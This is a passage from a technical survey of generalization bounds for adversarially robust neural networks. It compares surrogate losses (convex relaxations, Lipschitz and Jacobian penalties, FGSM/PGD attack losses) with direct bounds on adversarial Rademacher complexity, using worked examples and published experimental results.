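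The newest result concerns relaxations that treat many neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the best relaxation of this kind, which treats each whole layer optimally, can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. They formalized the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their example has two hidden units u₁ and u₂ and inputs in the square from −1 to 1:

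u₁ = ρ(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ρ(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

f(x) = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). A convex region that contains both points must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where f would be 0. But no input in the square produces u = (1, 1), and the true minimum of f is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant makes this gap arbitrarily large.

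A relaxation can be loose even if it covers several layers at once. For any fixed fraction below 100%, there is a network on which the best relaxation covering that fraction of the layers in a row is still loose. The construction inserts layers that copy their input, so that the parts of the network that need to be analysed together are too far apart for the relaxation to cover.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that every piecewise linear function has at least one encoding that the best layer-by-layer relaxation analyses exactly. For max(x₁, x₂) on inputs between 0 and 1, x₂ + ρ(x₁ − x₂) is one such encoding. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but a relaxation that also includes x₂ gives the true maximum of 1.

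Approximating a network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any surrogate computable in polynomial time, convex or not, must be badly loose on some networks. Only the slack on the trained network matters for a generalization bound, and none of these worst-case theorems determines it.

### Lipschitz constants as a surrogate

A much simpler surrogate subtracts a multiple of the network's Lipschitz constant from the margin. Let Λ be this constant or any upper bound on it, with changes in the input and in the vector of class scores both measured in the attack's ℓp norm. A theorem in Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, implies that an attack of size ε can lower the margin by at most 2^(1/q)·Λε, where q is the dual exponent. The factor is √2 for an ℓ2 attack and 2 for an ℓ∞ attack. The surrogate adversarial loss is then

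φ_γ( M(f(x), y) − 2^(1/q)·Λε )

For Network A with b = 2, the exact constant is 132, and the guaranteed margin is 99 − 26.4 = 72.6, the same as for the SDP surrogate. For Network B, the exact constant on positive inputs is 0.1, which gives the true worst case of 1.98. The exact constant is hard to compute for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little compute, but Brau and colleagues describe the result as typically far too pessimistic. For an ℓ∞ attack, a layer's constant is its largest row sum. The products are 240 for Network A and 2.1 for Network B, which lower the guaranteed margins to 51 and 1.58.

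Under an ℓ∞ attack, this product bound is never tighter than the tree transform, which at worst uses the same row sums. Under an ℓ2 attack the product bound can be tighter, because each layer's constant is then its spectral norm. For example, the Gaussian layer with 500 inputs and row sums of about 18 has a spectral norm of only about 2 if it also has 500 units.

The statistical analysis is as easy as for the semidefinite penalty, because Λ is the same for every training example and the proof of Yin and colleagues' theorem therefore still works. If every network in the class has a computed constant of at most Λ_max, the attack adds at most 2^(1/q)·εΛ_max/(γ√n) to the bound, whatever the depth. The rest of the complexity term can come from any standard bound for unperturbed networks.

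Limiting the Lipschitz constant alone, however, does not give a useful bound. *Does Order Matter* bounds the complexity of all functions with Lipschitz constant Λ on a region of diameter D, and the main term of the bound is proportional to (1 + ΛD)·n^(−1/d). CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and input dimension d = 3,072, so n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and the data barely reduce the bound. A useful bound needs a smaller class of functions, for example networks whose weights are also limited.

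Other Lipschitz results bound the robust risk directly. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) covers the class with a finite list of predictors and uses a Lipschitz property to show that every predictor in the class has nearly the same robust loss as one on the list. *TAROT* (2025) uses a local Lipschitz constant, which measures sensitivity only near the data, to bound the robust risk on data from a different distribution than the labelled training data.

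### Jacobian penalties are only approximate

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all class scores with respect to all inputs. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, penalize its size at each training example. For an ℓ∞ attack, their loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·ε·c·‖∇f(x)‖₁,₁

Here ‖·‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, c limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and λ is a factor the user chooses.

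The penalty comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as if it were linear around x. With λ = 1, the expression is an upper bound on that approximation, but the true adversarial loss can be larger. For example, suppose the correct class has a constant score of 0.1 and the wrong class has the score ρ(x₁ − x₂). At x = (1, 1.05) the hidden unit is off, so the Jacobian and the penalty are zero. An adversary with ε = 0.1 can move x to (1.1, 0.95), which raises the wrong class's score to 0.15 and changes the prediction.

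The ℓ2 version can fail to be an upper bound even when the network is linear. Wu and Li bound the first-order increase in the loss by ε/2 + (ε/2)z², where z is c times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and then drop the constant ε/2. If z = 1, the loss can increase by ε, while the remaining penalty with λ = 1 is only ε/2. They acknowledge that their surrogate is an approximate upper bound, because of both the Taylor approximation and the free factor λ, and rely on MNIST experiments to show that minimizing it also reduces the adversarial loss.

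Their generalization theorem therefore bounds the expected penalized loss on new data, but not the robust risk, because the inequality R_rob ≤ R_sur is missing. The proof also restricts the class to networks whose average Jacobian norm on the training set is below a limit. The standard bound doesn't allow this, because the class depends on the sample even when the limit is fixed in advance.

The complexity term is harder to control than for the semidefinite or Lipschitz penalties because the Jacobian norm varies across examples and can't be taken out of the Rademacher sum. Wu and Li need a separate covering argument for it. Using the largest gradient in the ball, as in the derivation of the semidefinite penalty, would restore a true upper bound.

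## Can the loss under a particular attack serve as the surrogate?

The Jacobian penalty estimates an attack's effect from the slope of the loss. A more direct idea is to run an actual attack and use the loss it reaches. Fix an attack such as FGSM, and let x_att(f) be the input it returns for the network f and the example (x, y). The attack loss is

ℓ_att(f; x, y) = ℓ( f(x_att(f)), y )

The loss under a particular attack cannot generally serve as the surrogate, because a surrogate adversarial loss must be at least as large as the adversarial loss. The attack loss is at most the adversarial loss, since x_att(f) lies inside the ball. It does contain no maximum and takes little computation, and adversarial training already minimizes it. Some researchers, including Xiao and colleagues, call the FGSM version a surrogate loss.

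### Why a formula for the attack helps

Both the worst input in the ball and the input that FGSM returns depend on the weights, but only the FGSM input has a known formula. In the ℓ2 version, called the fast gradient method (FGM), that formula is x_att = x + ε·g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss at x.

If two networks with similar weights have gradients g and g′, both of length at least κ, the gradient directions differ by at most ‖g − g′‖₂/κ, so the two attack points are at most ε‖g − g′‖₂/κ apart. A small change in the weights then moves the attack point only slightly, and covering arguments work again. Without the lower bound κ, the argument fails. For example, the gradients (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are almost equal, but their attack points are 2ε apart.

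In *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, Gao and Wang (2021) analysed the loss under the ℓ∞ version of FGSM. According to Xiao and colleagues, Gao and Wang assume that |∇ℓ(f(x), y)| ≥ κ everywhere in the domain, and κ appears in the denominator of their bound. In *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, Kouni (2025) says the bound grows as ε times the product of the limits on the layers' spectral norms.

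If the weight matrices also have low rank, the bound no longer depends on depth. A matrix of rank r passes on only r independent numbers, however wide the layer is. Gao's dissertation on the same work, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, explains that such a network is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. The number of layers inside that function doesn't matter as long as its Lipschitz constant stays bounded. Gao and Wang also proved that the complexity under FGSM is never below the ordinary complexity, and they checked the depth result on synthetic data. What they call adversarial Rademacher complexity is the complexity of the FGSM losses, not of the true adversarial losses.

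The gradient assumption is hard to satisfy. For cross-entropy with two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The more confident the network is, the smaller κ has to be, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

For the ℓ∞ attack, a lower bound on the gradient's norm is not enough for the argument above, because a single coordinate can still pass through zero and change sign. Requiring every coordinate to be at least κ in absolute value would be enough, but this is a very strong condition. If the gradient is also continuous, no coordinate can change sign within the ball, so the loss is monotone in each coordinate and FGSM finds the exact maximum.

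### A PAC-Bayesian bound for three attacks

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, had already bounded the error under three specific attacks. These are FGM, its iterated form PGM (another name for PGD), and Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM). WRM maximizes ℓ(f(x + a), y) − (λ/2)‖a‖₂² over all perturbations a, so it penalizes larger perturbations instead of restricting them to a ball.

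The proof uses the PAC-Bayesian method, which adds random noise to the trained weights. A guarantee for the noisy networks carries over to the trained one if, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output by more than γ/4 on any input. The bound grows with the divergence between two distributions over weights, one centred on the trained weights and one chosen before seeing the data. This divergence falls as the noise grows, so networks that tolerate more noise get better bounds. Under attack, noise in the weights affects the output both by changing the network and by moving the attack point. The lower limit κ controls the second effect.

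Let Π be the product of the spectral norms of all L layers, and let

Γ = Π · ( ‖W₁‖_σ + ‖W₁‖_σ‖W₂‖_σ + … + Π )

Γ is an upper limit on how fast the loss gradient can change as the input moves. For layers of width m and inputs of Euclidean length at most B, the theorem for FGM states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

Pr[ error at x_att ] ≤ T_att + O( √( [ (B + ε)² L² m log(Lm) · Φ + L log(Ln log(M)/δ) ] / (γ²n) ) )

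Φ = Π² · (1 + εΓ/κ)² · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖_σ²

Here T_att is the share of training examples whose margin at the attack point is at most γ, and M limits how unequal the layers' spectral norms may be. The activation function's slope must change gradually, which allows tanh and ELU but not ReLU. The training loss must also be smooth.

The attack multiplies the main term by about 1 + εΓ/κ. The norm of the loss gradient is at most Π, so κ is also at most Π. For five layers, each with spectral norm 1, Γ = 5 and κ is at most 1. The CIFAR-10 experiments use ε = 2.44, which makes the factor at least 13.2.

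PGM with r steps of size α replaces εΓ/κ by

(αΓ/κ) · (1 − qʳ)/(1 − q), with q = 2αΓ/κ

If q is below 1, this stays bounded however many steps the attack takes. Otherwise it grows exponentially with r. The experiments used 15 steps of size 2ε/15, or about 0.325, which gives q = 3.25 for the same five layers even with κ = 1. The attack then multiplies the main term by about 35 million. The theorem therefore formally covers PGM, but its bound is almost uninformative at these settings.

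### Spectral normalization in practice

The bounds suggest keeping spectral norms small during training. Farnia and colleagues divide each weight matrix by max(1, ‖W‖_σ/β), which caps its spectral norm at β, and choose β on a validation set. For AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, they report these accuracies. Each row uses the same attack for training and testing:

| Attack | Train | Test | Train, normalized | Test, normalized |
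|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| FGM, ℓ2 | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| FGM, ℓ∞ | 100% | 51% | 67% | 56% |
| PGM, ℓ∞ | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| WRM | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |

Normalization raised test accuracy under every attack but not on unperturbed images. In some cases, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank mostly because training accuracy fell. Under ℓ∞ FGM, for example, the gap fell from 49 points to 11, but test accuracy rose by only 5 points. For a ResNet trained against ℓ2 PGM, however, test accuracy rose from 49% to 55% while training accuracy rose from 99% to 100%.

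Spectral normalization helped more than the other regularizers. On AlexNet under ℓ2 PGM, validation accuracy was 48% without regularization, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalization. How the norm is computed also matters. An earlier method normalizes the convolution kernel instead of the whole convolution. With the kernel norms held at 1.6, the layers' actual spectral norms were 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy was only 55%.

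These results support spectral normalization as a training method, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The gradient lengths that Farnia and colleagues plot for normalized networks stay away from zero, but the plots cover only training examples. The theorem requires gradient lengths to stay away from zero at every point within ε of any possible input, and for every label.

### An attack can miss an error that exists

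Consider a network with one input and the margin

M(x′) = 0.5 + 2x′ − 20·ρ(x′ − 0.05)

At x = 0 the margin is 0.5. It decreases to the left, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to x′ = −0.1, where the margin is 0.3 and the network still classifies the input correctly. But at x′ = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the network misclassifies it. With a ramp loss and γ = 1, the FGSM loss is 0.7 and the adversarial loss is 1.

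If all data were copies of this point, a perfect bound on the FGSM error would be 0%, but the robust error would be 100%.

More steps don't help here if the attack starts at x, because PGD also moves left and stops at −0.1. A uniformly random start finds the error only if it lands to the right of 0.05, which has probability 1/4. Ten restarts would find it about 94% of the time.

This failure is called gradient masking. Damaging inputs exist nearby, but the gradient doesn't help the attack find them. In the example, the gradient is large and points the wrong way, but a gradient can also vanish. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3 can flip the label that the linear classifier with w = (2, −1) gives to x = (0.5, 0.2). Multiplying the weights by 1,000 changes no predictions, so the classifier is exactly as fragile as before. But the margin at x is now 800, and the cross-entropy gradient is about 10⁻³⁴⁷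 times the weights, which a computer rounds to zero even in double precision, so FGSM doesn't change the input.

A lower limit κ rules out vanishing gradients but not misleading ones, since the slope of the one-input network is either 2 or −18 wherever it is defined. Training against FGSM can even encourage masking, because it lowers the loss only at the point FGSM returns. It can do this by finding weights that send the attack in a harmless direction instead of weights that make the whole ball safe. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) discusses defences of this kind.

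With smooth activations one can repair the FGM loss by adding a correction. If Γ limits how fast the loss gradient changes, then a first-order estimate of the loss anywhere in an ℓ2 ball is off by at most Γε²/2. FGM maximizes that estimate, so

ℓ_adv ≤ ℓ_FGM + Γε²

The right side is a true surrogate adversarial loss, although the theorem of Farnia and colleagues doesn't bound it. For five layers with spectral norm 1, the correction is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 but about 30 at ε = 2.44. At the larger ε, the simple Lipschitz bound is far tighter, limiting the increase in loss to Πε = 2.44.

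WRM can also be repaired when λ is larger than Γ, because the penalized problem is then concave and gradient methods find its exact maximum. Adding λε²/2 to that maximum gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The WRM theorem bounds only the error rate at the points WRM returns, so it does not bound the robust risk.

### What these bounds are good for

A bound on the attack loss applies to the same loss that training with this attack minimizes. If the bound's complexity term is small, low training error under FGSM implies low test error under FGSM. Most experiments also measure this gap between training and test error under the attack.

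Some questions concern the success of a particular attack, regardless of whether a worse perturbation exists. For example, an adversary without access to a network can design perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022) bounds the difference between the transfer rates on training and test samples. The bounds suggest that a substitute that generalizes better produces more transferable attacks.

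Attack losses can also prove that a network is fragile, because a two-sided generalization bound gives a lower bound on R_att, and R_rob is at least R_att. A held-out test set gives the same kind of evidence with less effort.

### Unfolding networks

Kouni applies the FGSM approach to unfolding networks that reconstruct images from incomplete, noisy measurements. An unfolding network treats each iteration of a reconstruction algorithm as a layer and learns some of the algorithm's parameters. Kouni studies the unfolding network ADMM-DAD, in which all layers share one learned matrix. This matrix maps an image to a representation with few nonzero entries, and its number of rows, N, is larger than the number of pixels.

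The attack is ℓ2 FGSM, applied to the measurements in both training and testing. Kouni defines the error as a maximum over perturbations, then replaces that maximum with the error at the FGSM perturbation. The theorem therefore bounds the generalization gap in squared error under FGSM. It again assumes that the loss gradient has norm at least κ. This assumption excludes perfect reconstruction, because the gradient of the squared error is zero when the error is zero.

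The key step shows that the attacked network's output is a Lipschitz function of the learned matrix, with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers L and linearly with ε. Covering the possible matrices then covers the attacked networks as well. The constant enters the bound only through a logarithm, so with everything else fixed the gap is at most of order

√( N · L · log(1 + ε) / n )

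The growth in L and ε is much slower than in Gao and Wang's general bound, which contains ε times a product over layers. But the covering argument pays for every entry of the matrix. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the images are greyscale with 1,024 pixels and N is ten times that, so the matrix has about 10.5 million entries. With 50,000 training images, the square root of entries per example is 14.5, before the logarithm and the constants. The gaps Kouni measured for a ten-layer network are tens of thousands of times smaller or more:

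| Attack size ε | Clean test error | Test error under FGSM | Gap under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.000018 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.000041 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.000116 |

The theorem does better at predicting how the gap grows. From ε = 0.01 to ε = 1, √log(1 + ε) increases by a factor of 8.3, and the measured gap increased by a factor of 6.4. The gap also grew with the number of layers on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Kouni found similar growth under ten-step PGD, which the theorem doesn't cover.

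Increasing N lowered the test error at every attack size shown, both with and without the attack, even though the bound on the gap grows with √N. ISTA-net, a ten-layer unfolding network with an orthogonal matrix, did worse on CIFAR-10, with an error of 0.229 under FGSM at ε = 1. Its gap at that attack size was 0.0015, smaller than under the weaker attacks, because it reconstructed the training images almost as badly as the test images.

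## What do surrogate bounds say about a network trained against attacks?

Training against PGD minimizes the loss on the perturbed inputs that the attack finds, without using a surrogate. The generalization bounds for the SDP surrogate and the tree transform still apply to the resulting network if its weights stay within the limits fixed in advance. But several researchers doubt that the bounds are informative for such a network.

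### The objection

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, wrote that bounds on a surrogate "might not lead to meaningful generalization bounds on the original adversarial loss". Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, make the same point and add that the tree transform can be uninformative for deep networks because its looseness grows exponentially with depth.

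Xiao and colleagues go further, arguing in their introduction that the surrogate approach bounds the complexity of the wrong loss and therefore "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the same claim. In an appendix to the first paper, Xiao and colleagues take a milder position. They write out the chain of inequalities from the robust risk to the surrogate training risk, and so grant that the tree transform does limit the robust risk. Their remaining objections are that the training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimizes, and that the bound doesn't directly describe the gap between training and test performance.

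Both papers define a surrogate as a loss approximately equal to the adversarial loss, a definition that covers the FGSM loss, the tree transform and the SDP surrogate. The objection applies fully to the FGSM loss, because the loss under one attack is not an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The tree transform and the SDP surrogate are upper bounds, so they give some information about the gap.

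### What follows for the gap

Adding and subtracting the surrogate risks gives an exact identity in terms of the slack (surrogate loss minus adversarial loss):

robust gap = surrogate gap + average slack on the training set − expected slack on new data

Here the surrogate gap is R_sur(f) − R_sur,n(f). The slack is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves

R_rob(f) − R_rob,n(f) ≤ [ R_sur(f) − R_sur,n(f) ] + [ R_sur,n(f) − R_rob,n(f) ]

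The theorems of Yin and colleagues and of Khim and Loh bound the surrogate gap, and for a fixed class of networks the bounds shrink like 1/√n. Neither theorem implies that the training slack shrinks. For a network chosen before seeing the data, the training slack converges to the expected slack on new data as n grows.

The two slacks in the last term of the identity don't cancel on a network that has overfitted. Suppose the surrogate loss is 1 on every image, while the adversarial loss averages 0.04 on the training set and 0.53 on new data. The surrogate gap is then zero, but the slack is 0.96 on the training set and 0.47 on new data, and the difference of 0.49 is exactly the robust gap. Proving that the slacks cancel would require bounding the complexity of the slack itself, which contains the adversarial loss and so reintroduces the maximum.

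The same example explains why a bound on the surrogate's complexity does not imply a bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity. A class containing only the constant loss 1 has zero complexity, but the adversarial losses it bounds from above may be able to fit any pattern of random signs. Xiao and colleagues are right about this, and also right that no vanishing bound on the gap follows. But their sentence is too strong if it means that nothing follows, because the inequality does limit the robust gap for any network with little training slack. For linear classifiers, the tree transform has no slack, so the inequality becomes the ordinary bound on the gap.

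The slack an example contributes depends on its margin as well as on the surrogate. Let m* be the true worst-case margin and m ≤ m* the margin that the surrogate guarantees. Under the ramp loss, the slack is φ_γ(m) − φ_γ(m*), which is at most (m* − m)/γ. In a small illustrative network from Mao and colleagues, m* is 0.3 and IBP guarantees only m = −0.6. With γ = 0.3, the adversarial loss is 0 and the surrogate loss is 1, so the slack is 1, the largest possible value. With γ = 1, the adversarial loss is 0.7 and the surrogate loss is still 1, so the slack is 0.3.

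The slack is zero if the guaranteed margin is at least γ, even if the guarantee is crude. It is also zero if the attack succeeds, because both losses are then 1. In an extreme case, Xiao and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 without attacks, and PGD fooled it on every training and test image. That network has no slack and no robust gap, and every valid bound on its robust risk is at least 1. In general, the training slack can't exceed 1 − R_rob,n(f), so a network that resists attacks on more of its training set can have more slack.

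### Which of these quantities can an experimenter measure?

Three averages over the training set matter here:

loss under PGD ≤ adversarial loss ≤ surrogate loss

You can compute the loss under PGD by running the attack, and the surrogate loss by running IBP or, for networks with one hidden layer, by solving the semidefinite programs. The adversarial loss lies between the two, and computing it requires exact verification, which is feasible only for small networks. PGD can underestimate the adversarial loss. For example, Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

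So for a large network nobody can measure the slack directly, but the difference between the surrogate loss and the loss under PGD is a measurable upper limit on it. Call this difference the spread. Then

robust gap ≤ surrogate gap + spread

Experiments report the gap between the loss under PGD on new data and the loss under PGD on the training set. The same right-hand side also bounds this gap, because the loss under PGD on new data is at most the robust risk. This holds even though neither the attack nor the training procedure appears in the surrogate bound.

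### A loose case and a tight one

Under PGD attack, Yin and colleagues' PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 4% of the training set and 53% of the test set. We treat these error rates as losses to keep the arithmetic simple. We also suppose that the surrogate training loss is 0.99 and that the statistical terms (twice the complexity plus the confidence term) total 0.05. The second column describes an invented network with little slack.

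| | PGD-trained network | Network with little slack |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss under PGD | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Surrogate training loss | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Statistical terms | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Upper limit on robust risk | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| Upper limit on the gap | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The theorem holds for the PGD-trained network, but it explains nothing about that network's test error, because it would hold whether the error were 4% or 100%. For the other network, the same theorem with the same statistical terms rules out a gap anywhere near 49 points and guarantees that no attack of the stated size achieves an average loss above 0.38 on new data.

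A better surrogate could not move the PGD-trained network into the second column with statistical terms this small. If the spread were 0.02, the surrogate training loss would be 0.06 and the theorem would limit the robust risk to 0.11. But PGD alone already raises the error on test images to 0.53, so the spread and the statistical terms must add up to at least 0.49, whatever the surrogate. For the adversarially trained VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues, with training and test errors of 0.02% and 58.92%, they must add up to at least about 0.59.

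The surrogate is therefore only part of the reason the bound is large. On a network that overfits this badly, no surrogate can have both small complexity and a small spread. Even a bound using the exact adversarial loss, which has no slack, would need large statistical terms here unless PGD missed many errors on the training set. A tighter relaxation gives a better bound only for networks whose robust gap is small.

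### How large is the slack in practice?

Published measurements suggest that PGD-trained networks are close to the loose case. The clearest measurement is Salman and colleagues' result for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. The network's true robust error was at most 30.8%, but neither the best linear program nor IBP can certify an error below 60.1%, so at least 29 percentage points of the certified error come from looseness in the bounds.

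For larger networks, there is usually no certified error to report. Gowal and colleagues trained a network against PGD on MNIST with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 its error under PGD was 1.34%, but they could verify only trivial bounds, using an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image and a linear program as a fallback. This is limited evidence about IBP, because a solver running out of time doesn't show how loose a faster method's bounds would have been. On a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, they verified with IBP alone and again gave no verified error for the PGD-trained network. Its error under PGD at ε = 1/255 was 70.03%.

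Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.007 for their CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD with ε = 8/255, which means that IBP's output ranges were about 140 times too wide. At ε = 2/255, tightness was 0.001 and the ranges were 1,000 times too wide. If an attack can lower a margin from 4 to 3, IBP with ranges 140 times too wide subtracts about 140 instead of 1, and the surrogate loss is 1 for any γ. With a tightness of 0.007, IBP can certify an image only if the true effect of the attack is less than 1% of the margin.

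These tightness values are for very small boxes, and the ratio can change as the box grows and hidden units switch on or off. Mao and colleagues checked the approximation against exact values for small convolutional networks on MNIST. The average relative error stayed below about 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1, which is far too small to make much difference to a tightness of 0.007.

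The looseness of a bound depends on both the network and the surrogate, so a network with a loose IBP bound may still be robust, and another method may be able to certify it. Mao and colleagues also list a network trained with COLT, a method that uses a more precise relaxation and no IBP bounds. At ε = 2/255 its tightness was 0.009, nine times the value for the PGD-trained network, but IBP's ranges were still about 110 times too wide. Even so, the COLT network's certified accuracy was 60.7%.

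These figures describe test images, but the theorems depend on the slack on training images. For a PGD-trained network, the slack is probably even larger on training images, because the attack succeeds less often on them.

### Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

The critics propose bounding the adversarial Rademacher complexity directly instead. The robust gap is then at most twice this complexity plus the confidence term, and the bound does not depend on the slack. As in every proof of this kind, the difficulty is that each network's worst-case inputs change with its weights.

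Awasthi and colleagues did this for one hidden layer of m units. Suppose each hidden unit's weights have norm at most W in the dual of the attack norm, the output weights have absolute values that add up to at most Λ, and the training inputs have norm at most B in the attack norm. For ReLU networks with a single output, the complexity of the worst-case margins is then at most

WΛ(B + ε)/√n · ( 1 + √( d(m + 1) ln 36 ) )

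The last factor makes the bound much larger. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, it is nearly 1,190, while √n for MNIST's 60,000 training images is 245.

Their second theorem groups the training examples according to which hidden units are on, off or exactly at zero under the worst perturbation. Within a group the same units are active, so the network behaves like a linear function. This replaces the factor √(dm) with quantities that count the possible groupings and the groups in each. The bound is useful only if many examples share a pattern, because if every example formed its own group, the square root of the number of groups would cancel the 1/√n. The theorem also does not cover ℓ∞ attacks.

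Mustafa and colleagues obtain a bound for networks of any depth by discretizing the attack. They replace the ball of perturbations with a finite grid, fine enough that the loss hardly changes between neighbouring points, and add every grid perturbation of every training example to the dataset. These inputs are fixed, so standard covering arguments apply. With ten values per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image has 10³⁰⁷² perturbed copies, but the bound depends on this number only through the square root of its logarithm, which is about 84. In general, the grid multiplies the bound by a factor of order √d, where d is the input dimension. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of classes and the width of the layers, apart from their effect on the weight norms.

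The method works for rotations and shears of an image as well as for small changes to each pixel. A matrix of four numbers describes a rotation or shear, so the grid has four dimensions instead of 3,072 and the factor √d disappears. For certain smooth losses, Mustafa and colleagues also prove that the bound shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if the adversarial training loss is exactly zero.

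Xiao and colleagues discretize the weights instead. For two networks and one training example, let x̄ be the worst input for the network with the larger adversarial loss. At x̄, that network's ordinary loss equals its adversarial loss, and the other network's ordinary loss is at most its own adversarial loss. So the two adversarial losses differ by no more than the two ordinary losses at x̄. This x̄, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example, gives the two networks the common input that the standard comparison requires.

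The one-input network f(x) = v·ρ(x) from the first section shows why the choice of x̄ matters. With x = 1, ε = 0.5 and y = +1, the lowest score is 0.5 for v = 1, at x′ = 0.5, and −1.5 for v = −1, at x′ = 1.5, so the lowest scores differ by 2. The network with v = −1 has the larger loss, so x̄ = 1.5. The two networks' scores at x̄ differ by 3, which is an upper limit on that difference. Their scores at x′ = 0.5 differ by only 1, which is too small to be an upper limit.

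It remains to count how many weight matrices it takes to come close to every matrix in the class. The logarithm of this number is roughly the number of weights, at most Lh², times a term of order log L, because the errors of L layers add up. Taking the square root gives

adversarial Rademacher complexity ≤ O( (B + ε) · h · √(L log L) · M₁M₂ ⋯ M_L / √n )

M_j is the limit on the Frobenius norm of weight matrix j, B is the largest norm of a training input, and h is the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer, so h is at least 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The formula applies to ℓp attacks with p ≤ 2, an activation function such as ReLU, and a loss whose slope is at most 1. An ℓ∞ attack adds a factor of √d. Xiao and colleagues also construct a case in which the complexity is at least a constant times (B + ε)M₁ ⋯ M_L/√n, so those factors are unavoidable in general. This result leaves open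 whether h and √(L log L) are necessary.

*Bridging the Gap* largely removes the explicit dependence on width. Its cover consists of matrices that approximate a layer's output for every input in the perturbation set at once, so it no longer matters which input the adversary picks. The resulting bound on the robust gap is, up to logarithms and the confidence term,

B̃ · s₁s₂ ⋯ s_L · ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / (γ√n)

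where s_i limits the spectral norm of layer i, a_i limits the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and B̃ is the greatest Euclidean length of any perturbed training input. This has nearly the same form as the term A in Yin and colleagues' theorem for the SDP surrogate, but it holds at any depth and for the adversarial loss itself. The surrogate's original statistical advantage is mostly gone.

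### Do the direct bounds explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues use their bound to explain why adversarially trained networks generalize worse. In their VGG experiments, the product of the weight norms divided by the margin was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the generalization gap on unperturbed images was 26.34 points after adversarial training and 10.45 after ordinary training. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and improved generalization, but it also made the training set harder to fit, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely. These results are reasonable evidence that weight norms and generalization gaps are correlated.

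The rest of the explanation is weaker. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has a gap of 58.90 points under attack and 26.34 on unperturbed images. The weights are the same, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase to the remaining factors, which are larger in their adversarial bound than in the standard one. But much of that difference is the factor h, which comes from the method of proof. In the bound from *Bridging the Gap*, the attack changes only the input length, which grows from B to B̃, or about 6% for typical CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. A 6% increase in an upper bound can't account for a gap that more than doubles. The bounds, which exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, are also far too large to predict a gap, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

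### The training loss remains unknown

A direct bound limits the robust gap, but a guarantee on the robust risk also needs the adversarial training loss, which no efficient method computes for large networks. Substituting the loss under PGD could invalidate the guarantee, because PGD may underestimate the adversarial loss. The measured gap can also exceed the robust gap, by up to the amount that PGD underestimates the adversarial loss on the training set.

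Surrogates can fill this hole. Let R_cert,n(f) be any proven upper limit on the average adversarial loss over the training set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

R_rob(f) ≤ R_cert,n(f) + 2 · (adversarial Rademacher complexity) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The surrogate's complexity no longer needs to be small, because the surrogate is used only to certify the training images. One could use IBP for the easy images, a tighter semidefinite program for the harder ones and exact verification for the rest, without proving anything about how these methods generalize. For a large PGD-trained network, though, current verifiers would leave R_cert,n(f) close to 1.

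## What happens when a network is trained on the surrogate itself?

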